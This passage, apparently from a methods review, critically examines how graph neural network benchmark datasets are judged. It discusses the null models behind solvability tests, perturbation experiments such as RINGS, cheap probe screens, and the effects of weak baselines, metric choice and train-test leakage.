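If these links-only models mostly gave constant answers, two of the paper's other conclusions should be re-examined. Faber and colleagues interpret the near-match between the expected and actual FandE on MAG-CS as a sign that features and links are independent sources of information. A model that always predicts the same field would also produce nearly that result, provided the features work about as well for that field as for the others. Faber and colleagues also found that a GCN solves only 64.6% of the CiteSeer items that were solved from links, and suggested combining GNNs with links-only models. But the best GNN solves 69.9% of CiteSeer overall, so the GCN does only slightly worse on those items than the best GNN does on the whole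 dataset. That gap is unsurprising if the items are just the members of one or two classes.

For the graph datasets, the comparison splits three ways:

- **Proteins and Mutag.** On Proteins, where the task is to tell enzymes from other proteins, ForE is 64.3% and the largest class 59.5%. The items that the features solve are also a subset of those that the links solve, as they would be if both models mostly gave the same constant answer. On Mutag, ForE is 55.0%, below the largest class, and the features again solve a subset. Neither figure is evidence that a baseline learned anything.
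- **Reddit-B.** The two classes, discussions and question-and-answer threads, are equally large, so a constant answer would solve 50%. ForE is 77.5%. Class balance cannot explain that result.
- **IMDB-M.** With three equally large film genres, a constant answer solves a third of the items. Both baselines, their union and the best GNN are all below that. Since Faber and colleagues want benchmarks to have a low ForE, IMDB-M looks like their best dataset, when in fact no model in the study reliably solved much of it.

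The nodes in Reddit-B, like those in IMDB-M, have no features, and Faber and colleagues do not explain what their feature-only model received on these datasets. If every node got the same number, the model could still learn the size of the thread, which alone was enough for 72.1% in Errica and colleagues' tests. In that case, the model may have reached the 76.0% listed for Reddit-B under "Features" by using structure.

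The features in Proteins do carry a usable signal. In *Graph Kernels* (2020), a different survey, a method that only counts the nodes of each type got a ROC AUC of 77.7 on it, where a constant answer would get 50. That fits the strong result of Errica and colleagues' baseline, which uses the same counts. Features probably do mostly solve Proteins, but the ForE of 64.3% doesn't show this.

### A hundred runs are not a hundred guesses

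The binomial test also assumes that a model without information guesses independently in each run, but trained networks rarely do. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, trained GCNs and GATs 50 times per dataset, changing only the starting weights. Six of their seven datasets are also in Faber and colleagues' study. On PubMed, two GCNs disagreed on 2.6% of the papers on average. When one was wrong, the other usually made the same mistake, giving a different answer in only 5.8% of cases. Two independent guesses among PubMed's three classes would disagree two-thirds of the time.

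Now imagine a two-class dataset whose features are pure noise. An MLP will still pick up some arbitrary rule from its training items, and if it picks up much the same rule in every run, it will be right on about half the test items nearly every time. The test would count almost half the dataset as solved, although it is supposed to let through one item in a thousand. More seeds would not help, because they repeat the same rule. This objection holds even when the classes are perfectly balanced. (Klabunde and Lemmerich studied GNNs with full input, so how stable an MLP or a links-only model is remains an assumption here.)

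All 100 runs also use the same training set. Shchur and colleagues varied the training data too, using 100 random splits with 20 random initializations each, and found that a new split could change a GCN's PubMed score by almost ten points. Repeating runs with different seeds does remove one kind of noise. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) puts the expected gap between two single runs on Cora at about 1.3 points for a simple classifier trained on top of a GCN. But a 0.1-point difference between ForE and the best GNN, as on MAG-CS, is too small to interpret on a single split.

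On MAG-CS, an item counts as solved even if a model gets it wrong in 84 out of 100 runs. Faber and colleagues suggest that one trained model, or several combined, would get a solved item right, but a majority vote could easily fail on such an item. If most networks are as stable as the PubMed GCNs, though, few items are right in some runs and wrong in others, so the low cutoffs matter less than they seem to. Results were less stable on Amazon Computers, where two GCNs disagreed on 10.5% of the nodes and a third of one run's errors got a different answer in another run. A stricter cutoff might noticeably shrink the solvable sets on that graph. On Cora, the features solve 58.6% of the papers, and the MLP in Shchur and colleagues' comparison had an ordinary accuracy of 58.2%, so the two ways of counting can also give nearly the same result.

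### Weak baselines lower ForE

Default settings push the results in the other direction. Faber and colleagues kept the software library's default hyperparameters, gave every GNN three layers and capped the layer width at 128. They also compare the best of seven GNN variants with a single MLP. Katsman and colleagues' results suggest that tuning an MLP can raise its score on Amazon Computers a good deal, which would raise ForE too.

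Structure-only scores are probably further below the best achievable. When all nodes have identical features, a GNN can learn the shape of a node's surroundings but not who the neighbours are or which labels they have. In some datasets, shape is enough. In *Demystifying MPNNs*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) classified linked Wikipedia pages in the Chameleon dataset. Their GNN scored 79.4% with the original features and 77.9% when the number 1 replaced every page's features. It scored only 23.0% with these identical features when it averaged over neighbours. DGCNN had the same problem, but Faber and colleagues avoid it by choosing the best variant for each dataset.

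In a citation graph, a paper's subject is hard to predict from the graph's shape but much easier to predict from the known subjects of neighbouring papers. Label propagation, which uses those known subjects, scores 74.4% on Cora and 73.6% on Coauthor CS, compared with 34.6% and 13.6% for the links alone in the table. Faber and colleagues considered label propagation but rejected it because it needs some labels at test time, which a collection of separate graphs can't provide. That is a fair reason for the five graph datasets. In the eight node datasets, however, the known labels are part of the graph, so rejecting label propagation left out the strongest simple use of the links.

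Better structural baselines exist for whole graphs as well. Akula and colleagues summarised each graph in 48 numbers, including its size, density and how tightly its nodes cluster, without using the node features. They gave these numbers to two standard classifiers, whose average accuracy was 86.7% on Mutag and 89.0% on Reddit-B. The best of their four GNNs got 71.3% and 72.3%, and Faber and colleagues' links-only model solved 55.0% and 77.5%. So Mutag may well be largely solvable from structure, even though its ForE is only 55.0%.

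### A better null

The constant answer is the easier problem to fix. Let qₖ be the share of a model's answers, over all items and runs, that are class k. One can then test each item of class k against a success rate of qₖ instead of 1/c. A model that always predicts the same class has qₖ = 1 for that class and cannot exceed that rate, so no item counts as solved. The same is true of a model that predicts one class in half its runs and another in the rest, because qₖ is 1/2 for both classes and the model is right on their items exactly half the time.

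This would not catch an arbitrary rule that a network relearns in every run. Catching one would require shuffling the features or links between items, so that they carry no information about the labels, and training the same models again. Repeating this over many training splits shows how often the models get each item right without real information. An item would then count as solved only if the model with the real input, trained on the same splits, gets it right clearly more often. This requires at least twice as many training runs.

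The class sizes give a rough idea of which results would hold after a correction. The features solve 92.4% of the items on MAG-CS, where the largest class holds 22.6%, and 91.5% on MAG-Physics, where it holds 50.5%. No plausible correction would change the conclusion that features nearly suffice for these two graphs. If the links-only model really gave the same answer for every PubMed item, the ForE of PubMed would probably fall from 85.4% towards the 69.3% that its features solve, and the two baselines would lose their apparent advantage over the GNN.

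## What happens when one source is removed or randomised?

Researchers can also judge a whole dataset by training models on altered copies of it. Coupette and colleagues do this in their RINGS framework (Relevant Information in Node features and Graph Structure). They train the same kinds of GNN on several dataset perturbations, which are copies of a dataset with one source removed, replaced or randomised. If the GNNs do as well with random links as with the real ones, the real links weren't helping them.

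### Three ways to alter each source

| Version | Links | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No links | Every node gets a zero |
| Complete | A link between every pair of nodes | Every node gets its own identifier |
| Random | Each pair of nodes has the same chance of a link | Every node gets random numbers |

All of these keep the number of nodes the same. A GNN becomes a feature-only model when the graph is empty, and is close to a structure-only model when the features are complete, since those features are arbitrary identifiers.

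An empty graph and a complete graph contain the same information, because the number of nodes determines both, but the GNNs usually did better on the complete one. On NCI1 they reached 68.1% accuracy with all possible links and 56.3% with none. The higher figure is close to the 69.8% of Errica and colleagues' atom-counting baseline, so the GNN without links had left much of the information in the features unused. It is therefore worth testing several altered copies of a dataset, because a low score on one copy may only reflect a badly trained network.

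### Performance separability

Coupette and colleagues tuned 273 models on 13 graph-classification datasets, using GCN, GAT and GIN. They dropped the empty-features version because a GNN cannot learn from zeros, leaving the original and five altered copies of each dataset. For each copy and architecture, they tried the same 64 settings, chose the best by validation ROC AUC, and retrained it on new splits and seeds. For each version of a dataset, they used the scores from 100 runs of the architecture with the best average.

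Performance separability compares two such sets of 100 scores. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

KS = max over s of |F₁(s) − F₂(s)|

where F₁(s) and F₂(s) are the shares of runs in each set that score at most s. The statistic is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. To find out whether a gap could be chance, a permutation test pools the 200 scores, deals them into two random groups 10,000 times, and counts how often the gap is at least as large. The significance level was 0.01, with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the cutoff stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Six versions of a dataset give fifteen pairs to compare.

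If a task needs both sources, the original should separably beat all five copies. If it needs only the links, the original should beat the three copies with altered links. If it needs only the features, the original should beat the two copies with altered features. The next table gives mean ROC AUC, and each of its last two columns shows the best result among the copies that column covers.

| Dataset | Original | Best with altered links | Best with altered features |
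|---|---|---|---|
| MolHIV | 77.7 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| NCI1 | 84.3 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| COLLAB | 94.9 | 92.9 | 87.7 |
| Peptides | 59.1 | 59.6 | 54.9 |
| IMDB-B | 83.7 | 82.2 | 75.9 |
| IMDB-M | 70.4 | 68.4 | 62.3 |
| Enzymes | 82.8 | 84.0 | 73.0 |
| Mutag | 87.4 | 87.4 | 90.8 |
| AIDS | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| D&D | 76.2 | 83.0 | 77.3 |
| Proteins | 78.2 | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| Reddit-B | 84.6 | 87.5 | 86.2 |
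| Reddit-M | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.7 |

Only MolHIV, NCI1 and COLLAB show the expected pattern in both accuracy and ROC AUC. The MolHIV task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, and the COLLAB task is to predict a physicist's subfield from a graph of collaborators. Peptides comes close. AIDS, D&D, Proteins, Reddit-B and Reddit-M (the REDDIT-5K of earlier sections) meet none of the requirements. Deleting every link in Enzymes even raised accuracy from 57.2% to 61.5%, and replacing the links in D&D with random ones raised it from 69.1% to 76.7%.

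With 100 runs on each side, even a tiny difference can be statistically distinguishable. On MolHIV, accuracy was 96.8% on the original dataset and 96.6% on the best altered copies. A GNN given random features reached 96.5% accuracy with a ROC AUC of only 41, so nearly all of that accuracy comes from predicting the most common class. The eight-point gap in ROC AUC is much better evidence that MolHIV needs both sources.

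The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic also responds to differences in spread. On Mutag, the original and the complete graph both averaged 87.4, but their standard deviations were 15.5 and 6.7 points respectively. The original won under this test because of that difference. When Coupette and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which tests for a shift in ranks, no version of Mutag differed significantly from any other in ROC AUC. The conclusions for most other datasets did not change.

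### How different are the links and the features?

Performance separability takes a lot of computing and depends on the models and the task. Coupette and colleagues therefore add a measure that uses neither models nor labels. Mode complementarity (a mode is what this text calls a source) asks whether the links and the features place the nodes of a graph at similar distances from each other. One matrix, D_S, holds the distance between every two nodes according to the links, and another, D_F, the distance according to the features. After dividing each matrix by its largest entry, complementarity is the average difference between them:

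γ = (1 / (n² − n)) Σ |D_S(i, j) − D_F(i, j)|, summed over all ordered pairs of different nodes

In a chain of three nodes, a–b–c, counting steps along the links gives distances of 1 for ab, 1 for bc and 2 for ac. Dividing by the largest gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If each node has a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2 in order, the scaled feature distances are also 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so γ = 0. If the values are 0, 1 and 0, the scaled feature distances are 1, 1 and 0. These differ from the link distances by 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which average to γ = 2/3. RINGS uses Euclidean distance for the features. For the links, it replaces the step count with diffusion distance, which is meant to approximate how information spreads through a GNN.

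A high γ can be misleading. Suppose every node links to every other, and the only feature is a node's degree. All link distances are equal, so they become 1, and all feature distances are 0. Complementarity is then 1, its maximum, although neither source distinguishes any node from any other. To catch such cases, RINGS also computes each source's mode diversity:

Δ = 1 − |1 − 2m|

where m is the source's average distance after division by the largest. Diversity is 0 when all nodes coincide (m = 0) or are all equally far apart (m = 1), and reaches 1 at m = 0.5. For the links of the three-node chain, m is two-thirds and so is Δ.

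IMDB-M comes close to the misleading case. Its graphs link actors who appeared in the same film, and on average they contain 77% of all possible links. It has the highest complementarity of the 13 datasets, 0.73, but the diversity of its links is only 0.09.

Coupette and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence into recommendations. Realigning a dataset means remodelling it or giving it a different task.

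| Recommendation | Datasets | Diversity of the links |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | MolHIV, NCI1, Peptides | 0.55 to 0.61 |
| Realign | AIDS, D&D, Mutag, Reddit-B, Reddit-M | 0.51 to 0.72 |
| Deprecate | Enzymes, Proteins, COLLAB, IMDB-B, IMDB-M | 0.09 to 0.38 |

In this table, link diversity alone separates the datasets to deprecate from the rest, while performance separability only distinguishes those to keep from those to realign.

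That is how COLLAB can pass the first test and still be among the datasets to deprecate. Each of its graphs contains one physicist and that person's collaborators, so no two nodes are more than two steps apart. Its diversity is 0.30 for links and 0.27 for features. A better reason to distrust COLLAB is that its only node features are degrees, which are counts of links, so the lower scores with altered features don't show that it has a second source of information.

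Low diversity alone is weaker grounds for rejecting a dataset, since small differences between nodes might determine the label. High complementarity doesn't guarantee that the links are useful. On Peptides, replacing the links with random ones noticeably raised complementarity. Random links differ from the features, but they don't help predict what a peptide does.

*Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) applied RINGS to new node-classification datasets and treated complementarity above 0.5 as satisfactory. All of them passed both tests. MolHIV (0.42) and Peptides (0.38), two of the three datasets that Coupette and colleagues would keep, would fall below that cutoff, although the 2026 paper computed complementarity with a different distance.

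### Why the true graph can make a GNN worse

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues showed on an artificial task that useless links can hurt a GNN. They also found that links hurt performance on the Enzymes dataset, where a fixed architecture scored 64.2% without them and 58.2% with them. They traced the effect to how gradient descent, the standard training method, chooses among solutions.

Their analysis uses a GNN with one layer and no nonlinear function, which adds up its nodes at the end. Its output is

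w₁ · Σᵢ xᵢ + w₂ · Σᵢ deg(i) xᵢ

where xᵢ are the features of node i and deg(i) is its number of links. The second sum contains the degrees because each node passes its features to every neighbour, so a node with ten links enters it ten times. If some weights classify the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the smallest ones that do so with a fixed margin, where "smallest" refers to the sum of squares.

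Now suppose that the label depends only on the plain sum of the features and that every node has ten links. The second sum is then ten times the first, so the weights affect the output only through w₁ + 10w₂. If this must equal 1, a network that ignores the links has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, with a sum of squares of 1. But w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101 give the same output with a sum of squares of 1/101. Training therefore ends with ten times as much weight on the neighbours as on the node itself, even though the links carry no information about the label.

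This does no harm as long as every node has ten links. But in a graph with uneven degrees, the same network gives a node with no links 1/101 of the weight it gives a node with ten, while the true rule weights them equally. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that this can cause an error rate of at least 25% when the test graphs differ from the training graphs, even after training on unlimited data. They also trained a GNN on graphs in which every node had five links. It scored 100% on graphs where every node had ten or fifteen, but 75.9% on stars, in which all links go to one central node.

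When these GNNs score higher without links, the links did them more harm than good, but the links may still contain information about the label. To test this, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues made the degrees more even by adding links between nodes that had few, and marked which links were original. On Proteins, a graph transformer's score rose from 73.9% to 76.7%, compared with 74.1% for a model without links. They conclude that the links in Proteins are informative and that GNNs fail to exploit them.

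The evidence for that is suggestive at best. Scores vary by one to three points between runs, and the extra links also give nodes more ways to exchange information, which helped on NCI1 even when the links were meaningless. Repeating the experiment with the "original" marks placed at random would show whether the real links matter. On Enzymes, the same treatment only raised the best GNN to about 64%, level with the model that had no links.

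### The verdict depends on the models

A perturbation experiment compares trained models, so poor training can change its result. RINGS classifies the links of Reddit-B as uninformative because its GNNs reached 79.4% accuracy with random links and 78.1% with the real ones. But Bechler-Speicher and colleagues got 89.1% with GIN and the real links, and Akula and colleagues did equally well with simple classifiers that take summary statistics of the links as input and need much less compute. The links evidently contain a lot of information that the GNNs in RINGS didn't use.

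On Proteins, the best GNN in RINGS reached 60.3% accuracy on the original data, barely above the share of the largest class and far below the 73.7% of Errica and colleagues' best GNN. Replacing the features with identifiers raised accuracy to 72.3% in RINGS, but this gain probably reflects difficulties in training on the original features more than the features' value. The D&D result also needs caution. Coupette and colleagues describe D&D as having no node features, but Errica and colleagues' baseline used its node types and scored 78.4%, higher than RINGS got with real or random links.

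In *Do Higher-Order Models Win for Higher-Order Reasons?*, Bu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes, as when five people write a paper together. They replaced each group with links between every pair of its members and recorded how many groups each pair shares. A model that uses only pairs receives the same input as before, so its score shouldn't change. If a model designed for groups loses its lead over the pairwise model, that lead depended on the groups.

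Removing the groups was first tested on two artificial datasets. In one, only the grouping determined the label, and the group model fell from 100% to 50%, the level of guessing. In the other, pairs were enough to determine the label, and both the group model and the pairwise model stayed at 100%. On 18 of 25 existing benchmarks, the group model led the pairwise model by at least one point, and on 14 of those 18 it kept at least 80% of its lead after the groups were removed. On two others, Steam-Player and Twitter-Friend, the lead disappeared, as it should if the groups matter.

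The group model's largest lead, 44.4 points on Trivago, came mostly from a weak baseline rather than a better architecture for using pairs. On the altered data, it still led the pair model by 42.8 points. Bu and colleagues then let the pair model spread features over 256 more steps, which raised its accuracy on that data from 47.8% to 78.3%. Normalising its internal values brought it to 90.9%, slightly above the group model's 90.5%.

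### A redundant source looks useless

AIDS, a set of molecules labelled by activity against HIV, behaves much like the toy dataset in which A and B are both copies of the label. ROC AUC was 98.7 on the original, 98.6 without links and 99.5 with identifiers in place of features. These scores show that neither source adds much to the other. RINGS labels both sources uninformative, but a GNN needs some information about the label to score near 99. Some of that information may also come from the number of atoms, which is the same in every version of the dataset.

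In *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, Karn and Jensen (2025) examined GossipCop and PolitiFact, two datasets for detecting fake news from the way it spreads. Each graph has a news article at its root, and the other nodes are people who shared it or replied. The node features come from BERT, a language model. More than 75% of the nodes are one step from the root, which leaves little structure for a GNN to learn from.

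On GossipCop, four of the five GNNs scored between 91% and 92%. The fifth, GCNFN, scored 96.1%, but it feeds text features directly into its final layers, so its lead may not come from the links. An MLP that averages the node features scored 90.8% according to the results table, though the paper's text gives 93.9%. By either figure, it did about as well as most of the GNNs. PolitiFact has only 314 graphs, and its results are too noisy to rank the models.

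Karn and Jensen then rewired the links at random, and accuracy on GossipCop stayed above 90%. When they instead shuffled the features across all the graphs, GAT and GraphSAGE fell to chance, but GCN and GNNCL still scored about 80%. Karn and Jensen conclude that structure plays a negligible role in these benchmarks, but their results support this only for the exact pattern of links when the text features are available. Guessing would score 50% on two balanced classes, so 80% without usable features means that the graphs themselves contain a good deal of information about the label.

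Karn and Jensen suggest that the signal is the size or density of the graphs. In GossipCop the two are probably the same thing. The dataset has 5,464 graphs and exactly 5,464 fewer links than nodes, as it would if every graph were a tree, and in a tree the number of nodes fixes the number of links. Rewiring preserves that signal, so good results after rewiring can't rule it out. (Their artificial graphs provide a useful control: when only the shape of the graph revealed the class, the GNNs clearly beat the MLP.)

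One remedy is to add a copy of the dataset with both sources altered. If a model still does well with no links and identical features, it must be using the size of the graph. If it does no better than chance, but scores high with either source alone, the two sources are redundant. The definitions in RINGS allow such a copy, but its experiments alter only one source at a time.

The method of randomisation matters as well. On every dataset compared in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025), GNNs for node classification scored higher with noise as features than with the real features shuffled among the nodes. Both methods break the connection between a node and its features, but they give different estimates of how well a GNN can do from the links alone. For whole graphs, it also matters whether features are shuffled across the dataset or within each graph. Karn and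 Jensen shuffled them across the dataset, which can change the set of features in each graph. Shuffling within each graph preserves the count of every node type, so a baseline that only counts atoms would score exactly the same as before.

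## Can cheap probes find the datasets that need both sources?

Coupette and colleagues tuned 273 models to judge 13 datasets. Akula and colleagues propose graph label alignment, a screen that needs much less computation. It reduces each graph to two fixed summaries, one from its links and one from its features, and tests how well simple classifiers (probes) predict the label from each. On four test datasets, a single training run of four GNNs took 18 to 27 times as much computing time as one pass of the probes.

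### Two summaries and a subtraction

The structural summary contains 48 numbers. Twenty are counts of the graph's separate pieces and independent loops, taken at ten cutoffs that each keep only nodes up to a certain degree. Eight are eigenvalues of matrices built from the links, and the other twenty are plain statistics such as the numbers of nodes and links. The feature summary is the average of the node features.

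The probes are logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), which can also draw curved boundaries between classes. Akula and colleagues test them on each tenth of the graphs (a fold) in turn and average the accuracy of the two classifiers. They then define a quantity that this text calls delta-graph:

delta-graph = accuracy of the best GNN − accuracy of the better probe

Delta-graph was at most 2 points on 10 of 19 benchmarks. A probe beat all four GNNs on seven of those ten: Mutag, Tox21, Frankenstein, D&D, Proteins, MolHIV and AIDS. By contrast, the best GNN led by 43.3 points on Letter-High, a set of small graphs with 15 classes.

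Probe scores also correlate with GNN scores across the 19 datasets. Depending on the GNN, the correlation is between 0.80 and 0.94 for the structure probe and between 0.72 and 0.96 for the feature probe. Akula and colleagues conclude that how easily labels can be read from one source explains much of a benchmark's difficulty.

The number of classes explains much of this, however. The datasets have between 2 and 100 classes, so random guessing scores from 50% down to 1%. In the published results, chance accuracy alone has a correlation of 0.88 with the GCN's accuracy, compared with 0.94 for the average of the two probe scores. Among the twelve datasets with two classes, the probes' correlation drops to 0.76, and it drops to 0.39 when AIDS, a dataset that nearly every model solves, is excluded. The probes may still help rank two-class datasets, but a correlation of 0.39 across eleven datasets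 is weak evidence that they do.

### Why NCI1 shows no gain

Coupette and colleagues would keep three datasets, including NCI1 and MolHIV, whose delta-graph values are +0.9 and −2.2 respectively. At least one of the two diagnostics must be misleading here, and scores from two other studies help show which.

*Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (von Moos, Alain and Rieck, 2026) computes about thirty kinds of graph invariant on 26 datasets and uses them as inputs to XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. A graph invariant is a number that depends only on how the nodes are linked, not on how they are numbered. For example, the Wiener index is the sum of the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes, which is 4 for a chain of three nodes and 3 for a triangle. The study also tries the sum of the node features, an "aggregated" version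 in which features first pass along the links without learned weights, and combinations of these inputs.

In the other study, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained GNNs with and without the real features. The table combines the three studies' accuracies on NCI1.

| Input | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
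| Features | Probes on averaged features (Akula and colleagues) | 59.8% |
| Features | XGBoost on summed features (von Moos and colleagues) | 69.7% |
| Links | Probes on 48 numbers (Akula and colleagues) | 68.5% |
| Links | XGBoost on all invariants (von Moos and colleagues) | 75.3% |
| Links | GIN without the atom types (Li and colleagues) | 75.6% |
| Both | Best of four GNNs (Akula and colleagues) | 69.4% |
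| Both | XGBoost on invariants and aggregated features (von Moos and colleagues) | 80.0% |
| Both | GIN (Li and colleagues) | 80.5% |

The GNNs in the delta-graph study were weak. Their best score was eleven points below GIN's and six points below that of a GIN without atom types. The choice of architectures explains only part of this, because a GCN scored 76.9% on NCI1 for Li and colleagues but 68.3% for Akula and colleagues.

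One likely cause is that all four GNNs in the delta-graph study average over nodes at the end by default, which discards the size of the graph. The structure probe receives the number of nodes and links directly. On Reddit-B, whose nodes have no features, GraphSAGE, GAT and GPS all scored about 50%, as a model that only averages identical features would. The hyperparameter search was also narrow, with two or three layers and a single learning rate.

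If GIN replaced the weak GNNs, delta-graph on NCI1 would be about +12. But the 48-number probe is weak too. GIN beats the best structure-only score in the table by about five points, and XGBoost does nearly as well without a GNN. So using both sources does help on NCI1, as Coupette and colleagues found, but by much less than a comparison with the simple probes would suggest.

### The wrong metric on MolHIV

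On MolHIV, always predicting the most common class gives an accuracy of about 96.5%. In Li and colleagues' tests, GIN scored 96.9% and the feature-only baseline 96.6%. Akula and colleagues report accuracies of 74.5% for their best GNN and 76.7% for the structure probe, both about 20 points lower than always predicting the most common class. They may have given the rare class extra weight in training, which lowers plain accuracy, but then a two-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence about which model predicts better.

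Tox21, another molecular dataset, looks similar. Its delta-graph is −15.0 because the GNN scored 73.7% and the probe scored 88.7%, whereas Li and colleagues' GIN and baseline scored 91.3% and 91.1%. The large negative value probably comes from how the models were trained or scored.

Changing the metric does not produce a gain by itself. In a separate experiment with random splits, Akula and colleagues measured ROC AUC on MolHIV and got 71 for the structure probe, 67 for the feature probe and 69 for a GCN. But they ran that GCN once, without tuning, and at its default threshold it gave essentially every molecule the same label.

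Better models do gain from using both sources. Von Moos and colleagues tested on molecules whose core structures were absent from the training data (a scaffold split). They reached a ROC AUC of 74.0 with features, 71.5 with invariants, and 77.0 with invariants and aggregated features, which is three points above features alone. Their features include the types of the bonds at each atom, so the features-only score already reflects a little structure and the true gain may be larger.

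They also list published results for the dataset. D-MPNN, a message-passing network, scored 77.1, and Uni-Mol scored 80.8. Uni-Mol learns from three-dimensional molecular shapes, so its higher score can't be attributed to combining the same two sources. On both datasets, the "keep" verdict is better supported than the near-zero delta-graph, and on MolHIV both the metric and the models limited what the test could show.

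### Weak baselines make datasets look better

Enzymes shows the opposite error. Coupette and colleagues would deprecate it, but its delta-graph is +14.1, which would make it one of the more useful benchmarks. The best GNN scored 50.7% and the better probe 36.5%. When Akula and colleagues described each feature by its spread and skewness as well as its average, the feature probe rose to 51.1% and the GNN's lead was gone. (The pooled baseline of Errica and colleagues reached 65.2%, still without links.)

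Akula and colleagues describe delta-graph as an upper bound on what relational modelling adds under their protocol, since the probes are deliberately simple. They also warn that it depends on how well the GNNs are tuned. This matters on NCI1, where the bound was 0.9 points but the real gain was about five. A large delta-graph also doesn't establish that a dataset needs both sources, because a GNN can get one just by using a single source better than the probe does. On NCI1, GIN beats the structure probe by seven points using only links.

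Li and colleagues tried to turn such gaps into a single score for a dataset, its effectiveness. They compare a GNN with a baseline twice, once for features and once for structure, and add up two terms of the form

|δ| / (R(c − 1)) × (1 − R) / (1 − 1/c)

where δ is the difference between the two models, R is the lower of their scores and c is the number of classes. The second factor gives more credit when the weaker model leaves much room for improvement. With two classes, a rise from 80% to 90% is worth 0.05 and a rise from 50% to 60% is worth 0.2.

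The formula uses the absolute value of δ, so a dataset's effectiveness also rises when the baseline wins by more. On D&D, the feature-only baseline beat the best GNN by 76.1% to 72.2%, which raises D&D's effectiveness. Effectiveness also depends heavily on the number of classes. The same rise from 80% to 90% contributes about a sixteenth as much with ten classes as with two.

A more serious problem is that the baselines were too weak. For structure, Li and colleagues used only the average degree of each graph. This scored 50.6% on NCI1, 25 points behind the GIN without atom types, but the invariants in the table close that gap completely. For features, their baseline on the MNIST graphs adds up the features of all image patches before classifying the graph, which loses the positions of the bright patches. It scored 24.1% against 78.5% for GIN, which made MNIST look like a dataset with a large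 gap. Dwivedi and colleagues' MLP, which also ignores links, scored 95.3% on what appear to be the same graphs.

Li and colleagues handle the MolHIV problem well. They computed effectiveness with both accuracy and ROC AUC, and MolHIV's effectiveness rose from nearly 0 with accuracy to 0.4 with ROC AUC.

### Datasets that defeat both probes by design

Each probe measures only one source, so both can miss a label that depends on how the two fit together, as with XOR. Akula and colleagues build their Twins datasets so that the classes differ only in which nodes get which of three types. They make several copies of each random graph of about 100 nodes and place the types differently in each copy.

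In one class, node types are placed at random. In the others, a rule ranks the nodes by their position in the graph and gives each third of the ranking its own type. Of the four rules, one uses the distance from a node at the edge of the graph, one uses how deep a node lies in the densely linked core, and two use measures of centrality. The binary version has one rule-based class and the three-class version has two.

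GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT, GPS and DiffPool (a GNN that merges nodes in stages) scored between 43.0% and 49.8% with two classes and between 27.6% and 33.1% with three. Akula and colleagues attribute these scores to pooling.

The probes did much worse than guessing. With two classes, where guessing should get 50%, the structure probe scored 27.3% and the feature probe 24.7%. With three classes, where guessing should get 33%, they scored 14.1% and 12.0%. The likely reason is that copies of the same graph landed in different folds. Two copies are identical inputs to the structure probe but have different labels, so a classifier that memorises its training data will give the test graph its copy's label and be wrong.

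Memorisation could explain the reported average accuracy of 27.3%. With ten folds, the second copy of a test graph is in the training data about 90% of the time. A classifier that memorises perfectly would get all of those cases wrong and half of the rest right, for an accuracy of 5%. If the SVM did this and logistic regression guessed, their average would be 27.5%. Akula and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two classifiers on Twins, so this remains an inference.

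The same thing may have affected the GNNs. All 50 of their scores on Twins are below chance, whereas guessing should put about half of them above it. The leak also lets a program get about 95% on the binary task by finding a training graph with identical links and answering with the opposite label, without using the location of any feature. Keeping all copies of a graph on the same side of the split would remove both problems.

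### Interactive, noisy or badly probed?

When both probes fail on a real dataset, the label may depend on an interaction between the sources, it may be mostly noise, or the probes may have missed something in one source. Akula and colleagues acknowledge all three possibilities and suggest rerunning the probes with five stronger classifiers. On Letter-High, this raised the feature score by 21.5 points. But stronger classifiers can't recover information the summary omits. On Enzymes, they added 5.6 points to the feature score, while the richer summary added about 15.

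Their own example of a realistic interactive task may well have been badly probed. They turned Cornell, a graph of university web pages, into 183 small graphs, each made of one page and its immediate neighbours and labelled with the category of the central page. The feature probe scored 31.3% and the structure probe 17.8% on this five-class task. But the feature probe averages the words of the central page with those of its neighbours, and the graphs have only four pages on average. On Ritzert's leaderboard for the original Cornell task, MLPs that read only the page itself are among the strongest models. Each small graph also marks its central page with an extra feature, so a feature-only model could pick out that page's words.

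Showing that the label depends on an interaction requires a positive control, which is a model that uses both sources and succeeds where the single-source models fail. The results of von Moos and colleagues include a good example, a dataset of 334,410 small electronic circuits. The score is the relative squared error, which is 1 for a model that always predicts the average and 0 for a perfect one.

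| Input to XGBoost | Error |
|---|---|
| Invariants | 0.93 |
| Summed features | 0.74 |
| Invariants and summed features | 0.69 |
| Aggregated features | 0.20 |

Concatenating the two summaries barely reduces the error, because neither records which components are connected. Passing the features along the links before summing them keeps some of that information and cuts the error by more than two-thirds. Without the last row, the dataset would look mostly noisy.

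This also limits one of the study's recommendations, which is to conclude that structure probably plays only a marginal role if invariants add nothing to the features. On the circuits, the links matter a great deal even though invariants add little to the summed features and almost nothing to the aggregated ones. On Twins, with the copies kept together, invariants would add nothing.

Akula and colleagues report no model that solves Twins, but a control should be easy to build for at least one of the rules. The PageRank rule orders nodes by how often a random walker would visit them. In a graph whose links have no direction, this order largely follows each node's degree, the number of links it has. A control could therefore compare the average degree of nodes of the first type with that of nodes of the third. If degrees are roughly bell-shaped and the two orders agree, the averages differ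 by about 2.2 standard deviations under the rule but typically by only about 0.25 under random placement, so a single threshold would separate the classes almost perfectly.

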